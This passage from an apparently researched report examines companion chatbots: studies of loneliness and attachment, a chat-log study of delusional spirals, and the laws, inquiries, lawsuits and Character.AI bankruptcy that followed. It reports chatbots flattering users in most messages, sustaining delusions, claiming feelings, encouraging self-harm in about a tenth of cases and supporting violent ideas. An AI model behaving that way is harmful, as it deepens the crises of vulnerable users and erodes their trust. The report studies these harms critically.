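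That sequence is plausible, but the follow-up survey measured its last three parts (current use, time with people, well-being) at the same time. The figures would look the same if people had lost friends during the year, felt low and turned to a chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original participants didn't return for the follow-up.

Loneliness may well be both a cause and a result of chatbot use, with each reinforcing the other. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, described another year-long study, of adults in four English-speaking countries, which suggested that lonely people seek out chatbots for company and may then grow lonelier. How strong each effect is remains unclear.

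### Losing GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after an outcry. Grace Huckins interviewed several of the people affected for MIT Technology Review's *Why GPT-4o's sudden shutdown left people grieving* (2025). All were women between 20 and 40, and all but one considered GPT-4o a romantic partner. The exception was June, a Norwegian student who started using it for schoolwork and later wrote stories with it and relied on it while dealing with a chronic illness. When ChatGPT suddenly seemed to forget things and write like a robot, she realized how attached to GPT-4o she had become.

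Some of these women had human partners, and all told Huckins that they had close relationships offline, contrary to the stereotype of the isolated user. Their grief is good evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show whether their relationships with chatbots were good for them. People mourn bad relationships too, and Huckins noted that someone with a delusion encouraged by a chatbot would presumably also praise that chatbot. Users who didn't mind the change to GPT-5 had no reason to come forward.

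*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a larger study led by Julian De Freitas, who also ran the study of goodbyes. His team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika in the 30 days before and after a major change to each chatbot. The changes were the launch of GPT-5 for ChatGPT and the sudden removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 for Replika. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum and from 13% to 38% on Replika's. Many users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 15% of the ChatGPT posts expressing this kind of loss, and about 20% of the Replika ones, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

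Given the timing, the updates probably caused the change in mood. But Reddit attracts the keenest users, and the wording of a post can't establish a diagnosis. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI can bring "a sense of security and support", and he doesn't regard it as a problem in itself. He worries that it leaves people exposed to whatever the company does next. On that view, the harm in August 2025 came from the withdrawal, and OpenAI could have reduced it by giving users time to prepare.

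### Delusions in the chat logs

AI-associated delusions are false beliefs that form or grow in long conversations with a chatbot. The press calls them "AI psychosis", although psychosis usually involves other symptoms too, such as hallucinations or disorganised thought. O'Donnell wrote about these delusions in a March 2026 article on a study of real conversations.

That study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the study can't show how common the problem is. The great majority of the conversations they could trace to a model were with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. Yet all 19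 participants expressed romantic interest in their chatbot or friendship towards it, and all wrote as if it were sentient. One of them died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

There were too many messages to read closely, so the researchers wrote 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to have feelings", and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score every message against them, with the three preceding messages as context. On a sample of 560 messages that the researchers also judged by hand, the model matched the human majority 78% of the time. Two researchers also read every message the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and kept 69 of the 81 suicidal ones and 82 of the 133 violent ones. They could remove false positives this way, but not find messages the model had missed.

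More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Often the chatbot rephrased a user's idea, praised it and said it had enormous implications. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as it did otherwise. O'Donnell's mechanism would produce that pattern, but it would also appear if users who were already devoted to the chatbot were more inclined both to flirt and to keep talking.

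When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in only 56% of cases. In about 10%, it encouraged or assisted self-harm. O'Donnell reported that chatbots supported violent ideas in 17% of the relevant cases, which matches the body of the paper. But the paper's introduction and chart give the figure as a third, as does the online summary by Moore and colleagues, which lists 16.7% as the share of cases where the chatbot *discouraged* violence. The 17% seems to be that figure reported by mistake, so the true rate of support for violence is probably twice what O'Donnell reported. Both percentages are based on 82 messages from at most 19 people, so one or two long conversations could change them considerably.

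### Who starts the delusion?

Chat logs cannot show whether companion chatbots cause dependence or mental-health crises. They don't record what a person believed before the first message or would have come to believe without a chatbot, and these logs came without diagnoses or medical histories. Patients described delusions about an "influencing machine" as early as 1919, and delusions later incorporated radio and television, which did not necessarily cause them.

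Still, some of the logs make it hard to believe that the chatbot was purely passive. One participant started out using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about such experiences for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, and Moore and colleagues report that the interviews support the evidence from the logs. But many of the interviewees also took part in the log study, so the interviews are not independent confirmation.

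In April 2026 several of the same researchers published a statistical study of the question. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each message endorsing a delusion makes later delusional messages more likely, and that this effect fades over time. It estimates how strong the effect is and how fast it fades in four directions: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to its own later messages.

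A model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs far better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. The user's influence on the chatbot was more than four times as strong as the chatbot's on the user, but it halved in under half a turn, while the chatbot's influence on the user lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest overall. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. This effect took about two and a half turns to halve, and it built up with each new endorsement. Users therefore tended to set off sudden jumps in delusional talk, which chatbots tended to sustain.

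Mehta and colleagues caution that their method tests only whether one side's messages help to predict the other's, which is necessary for causation but doesn't prove it. Something outside the chat, such as several nights without sleep, could affect both sides' messages. The data come from the same 19 people, and the labels record what a message endorsed, not what its writer believed. An experiment would settle whether one side influences the other, but researchers would have to try to induce delusions in volunteers.

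If the main problem is that the chatbot stays consistent with what it has already said, testers should check whether a model can recover after endorsing a delusion, not only whether it avoids the first mistake. The finding also lends some support to O'Donnell's proposal that chatbots end harmful conversations, since a new chat would start without the earlier messages. But that might not be enough, because one participant got the chatbot to write a message that preserved its personality and pasted it into each new conversation.

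## Which laws, inquiries and lawsuits followed?

Guo never learned whether a filter in Nomi had failed or whether the app had none. On 16 October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner served legal notices on Nomi's maker, Glimpse AI, and on Character.AI, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they had protected children from July to September that year. eSafety warned that they could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day if they did not comply. Its announcement cited general concerns about sexual conversations, suicide and self-harm, and did not mention Guo's article.

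### What Glimpse AI told the regulator

eSafety published the answers in March 2026 in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Glimpse AI reported seven staff, none of whom worked only on safety. When Nomi detected self-harm in a user's message, it did not direct the user to help. Half of the models behind the service, including the company's own, had no tool to check users' messages for self-harm. Glimpse AI explained that, in its view, a language model learns to notice distress during training, and a properly trained model responds "intuitively and empathetically".

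So probably no separate filter checked the text chats with Erin or Crystal. The answers describe a period some months after Nowatzki's tests, and eSafety did not verify them, but a company has little reason to understate its safeguards. They also match what the company had emailed to Guo. Cardinell's assurance that Nomi refers users to crisis resources may be true when the model happens to generate a referral, but that would not guarantee one every time.

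The findings on Nomi's output are harder to use because eSafety gives two different figures for the share of Nomi's models with no check for self-harm in their output: 17% in its text and 83% in its chart description. Judging by the other percentages, Nomi ran on about six models, so either one or five of them lacked the check.

Glimpse AI had thousands of beta testers try its own model, and it held back models that failed its self-harm checks. It counted only two confirmed user reports about self-harm worldwide in the three months, compared with 642 at Character.AI. The low count looks better than it is, because Character.AI is far larger and the count includes only reports of material that broke a company's terms of service. Nomi's terms did not specifically prohibit generating instructions for suicide.

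For age checks, the four companies relied on app-store ratings or the ages users declared when they signed up. But few Australian children seem to have used Nomi. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 0.3% (about six children) had ever tried it, while 5% had tried Character.AI.

Glimpse AI has since given every Nomi chatbot a hidden instruction to reject child abuse material and the encouragement of self-harm. A model can fail to follow such an instruction, and the instruction is not a crisis referral. The company also promised "further age assurance functionality", according to eSafety. The other companies went further. Chub AI withdrew from Australia, Chai ended free access there, and Character.AI removed chat for under-18s.

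Since 9 March 2026, Australian industry codes have required companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children and to provide crisis information. A company that defies a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

### Why most rules centre on minors

eSafety's questions were about children, although Guo's story was about an adult. Most American measures have the same focus, and two other cases help to explain it.

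Three weeks after Guo's article, O'Donnell reported on Botify AI, the site with celebrity bots. He chatted with bots that imitated actors in teenage roles, such as Wednesday Addams and Hermione Granger. The bots gave their age as under 18, flirted, offered "hot photos", and in some cases dismissed age-of-consent laws as arbitrary. Botify AI removed these bots after O'Donnell asked about them, but others stayed up. The company told him that its filters against underage characters did not always work.

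The minor in that story was the character, not the user, so an age check would not have prevented what happened. But the story made the sexual side of the industry hard to defend, and lawmakers of any party can oppose that side without political risk.

Megan Garcia's lawsuit had more influence. Garcia, who lives in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that the company had designed a product that drew children into dependence and sexual conversation. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the suit go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling is also relevant to Nomi, because its maker uses the language of free speech when it calls guardrails "censorship".

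Nowatzki's case, in which nobody was harmed, gave lawmakers none of this. The constitutional objections to restricting what people may read or discuss are also stronger for adults than for children, and even Cardinell supports keeping minors off companion apps. As a result, most of the new rules protect adults least, although Nomi's best-documented failure involved an adult.

### California and New York

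The first two state laws partly cover adults. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) on 13 October 2025. New York had passed its law earlier that year with the state budget. *Section 1700* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines the New York law's terms, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law) sets out the duty to respond to suicidal users, *Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025) covers notices, and *Section 1703* (New York State Senate, 2025) covers penalties.

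| | California (SB 243) | New York (2025 law) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those that give human-like replies and are *capable* of meeting a user's social needs | Those *designed* to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue |
| Duties to all users | A protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including crisis referrals; a notice that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled | A protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal or self-harm expressions, including crisis referrals; a notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start (once a day at most) and every three hours |
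| Extra duties to known minors | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI; a reminder every three hours to take a break; reasonable measures against sexual images and against urging the minor to have sex | None |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, paid into a suicide prevention fund |

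New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Most of California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to another law firm, Bass, Berry & Sims.

California's definition is broader than New York's. ChatGPT can clearly meet someone's social needs, as people who mourned GPT-4o showed. New York's definition covers only systems with all three design features and excludes those that companies design and market mainly for research or technical assistance, so OpenAI could argue that the law does not apply to it. Nomi's maker sells it as a companion and would have difficulty making that argument under either law.

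Nowatzki lives in Minnesota, so neither law would have protected him. An adult in New York who sent Crystal the same messages should now get a crisis referral. Nomi's mid-2025 practice, as eSafety described it, would have been hard to reconcile with that requirement a few weeks later.

The New York and California laws mainly require companies to have a protocol, and a company can have one that sometimes fails. New York's law does not separately forbid a chatbot to encourage suicide, though encouraging it would hardly count as "addressing" the user's suicidal thoughts. California's protocol must aim to prevent such content, which is closer to what went wrong with Erin and Crystal. However, an adult in California can sue only after being injured, so someone who found the fault but was not injured, like Nowatzki, would have no case. New York's attorney general can act before anyone is injured.

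Two statements in the magazine are wrong about these laws. Its January 2026 entry on AI companions, in a list of breakthrough technologies, mentions a California law signed in September. The date fits SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which requires the biggest AI developers to publish their safety practices. The law mentioned can't be SB 243, which covers companions. Guo also wrote in November 2025 that New York requires companies to report expressions of suicidal ideation. New York's law requires them to detect such expressions and refer the user to help. Reporting to a state office is a California requirement that begins in July 2027.

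Each company will have to report how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous year and describe its protocols, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data. The reports should be useful, but a count of referrals won't show how often a chatbot should have made one and didn't.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul wrote an open letter to AI companies in November 2025, reminding them that the new law on AI chatbots was in force (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025). A year later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI laws, for which she was still hiring.

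### New York's second law

On 28 October 2026 Hochul signed a much stricter law for minors. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists a dozen "unsafe" features. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is a human character or has emotions, claim a personal relationship, offer personal opinions, flatter, encourage secrecy, or produce sexually explicit material. It also may not endorse or facilitate suicide or self-harm. These limits leave very little of what makes a chatbot a companion, so the law comes close to banning companion chatbots for minors.

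It also covers more products, because its definition includes any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. A system for research or technical assistance is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics, so ChatGPT is covered when the user is a minor.

The law will also affect adults. A company may offer the prohibited features only after verifying by an approved method that the user is an adult, and a user's own statement about age counts only if they say they are a minor. Nomi's old age gate, which asked users to type a birth date, would fail. The law meets Cardinell's condition that age checks preserve anonymity, since companies must offer at least one method that either requires no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them. Adults who pass the check can use the unrestricted product, and the ban on encouraging suicide no longer applies to them, though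 it is hard to see why that ban should protect only minors.

One clause bars chatbots from using what a minor disclosed about mental health in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. Legislators evidently wanted to stop companies from using intimate memories to deepen attachment, but the clause could backfire. If a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday night, the chatbot may have to respond on Tuesday as though the teenager had never mentioned them.

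*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press article, quoted Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, objected that several categories are broad or undefined, and asked where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The ban on flattery is an obvious example, because researchers have measured so much flattery in ordinary models. Companies will want to know where the line is, since penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

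The starting date is uncertain. The bill's text and Levy both give 1 January 2027, but *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), a local report on James's announcement, gives June 2027. New York's legislature often amends a law soon after the governor signs it, which might explain the later date.

California took a different approach in September 2026, when Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. An audit could catch problems that a list of forbidden outputs misses, provided the auditors see real conversations.

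### Washington

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, make money from users' engagement and handle what users disclose. The orders went to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Glimpse AI. The agency issued them under its power to collect information for a study, so it was not accusing any company of breaking the law.

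Members of Congress have proposed further legislation. The GUARD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Dick Durbin, would let people, including adults, sue AI developers under product-liability rules. But in late October 2026 Levy still described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI", and President Trump has warned the states not to regulate it.

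### The lawsuits

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and those of families in Colorado, New York and Texas, without disclosing the terms. Because of the settlements, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused a death. The judge's preliminary ruling of May 2025 is still the main legal guidance other companies can take from the Garcia case.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* confirmed. The company's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributed the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", which is too broad to show how much the lawsuits contributed. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported debts of more than $50 million and said the company cited high development costs as the reason. The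 lawsuits probably hurt the company, but running large models for millions of mostly young users is expensive in any case.

Matthew and Maria Raine brought the best-known suit against OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, responding in court that Adam had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times.

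That number shows that the crisis referrals worked as designed, but also that a chatbot can issue dozens of them while the conversation keeps getting worse. SB 243 and New York's first law both rely heavily on referrals. If the Raines' account is right, a chatbot could meet the most specific duty in either law and still fail to protect the user.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it broke consumer-protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that Florida had already sued in June, and that the eight attorneys general accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", which addresses the allegation about children but not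 the one about adults. Such suits may matter more for adults than the companion laws do, because they concern what a company promised all its customers.

### Who gets the conversations?

In November 2025, Guo complained mainly that the state laws leave out privacy. AI companions depend on users to disclose their routines, their innermost thoughts and questions they would not ask another person. The more a user discloses, the better the chatbot becomes at keeping that user engaged, and the company collects intimate text that it can use to train further models.

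The texts of both laws support her objection, since neither limits what a company may do with the chats. The only privacy clause in SB 243 keeps personal information out of the annual reports. Glimpse AI, Chai and Character.AI all told eSafety that they train their models on users' conversations. New York's second law partly addresses the objection with its twelve-hour limit and a power to have unlawfully obtained data destroyed, but its protections are for minors.

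Character.AI's bankruptcy has made her argument a practical problem. In October 2026 a group of states warned that a buyer could acquire millions of sensitive conversations and voice recordings, according to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026). Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reported that they asked the Delaware court to address privacy and the protection of minors before any sale of data. Rijo (2026) found that the company's 48-page draft contract contained none of the nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

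On 2 December Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition the winner of its bankruptcy auction. The firm's bid for the platform was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The deal includes 21 million user accounts. Disney will pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

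In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that the deal is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". The new owner will run the service, and chat histories will move with it so that people can carry on where they left off. That is a fair distinction, but another company will still hold what users confided to Character.ai unless they delete their accounts first. The accounts and data of under-18s will not move. The court is due to consider approving the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, which is the states' remaining chance to win the same protection for adults.
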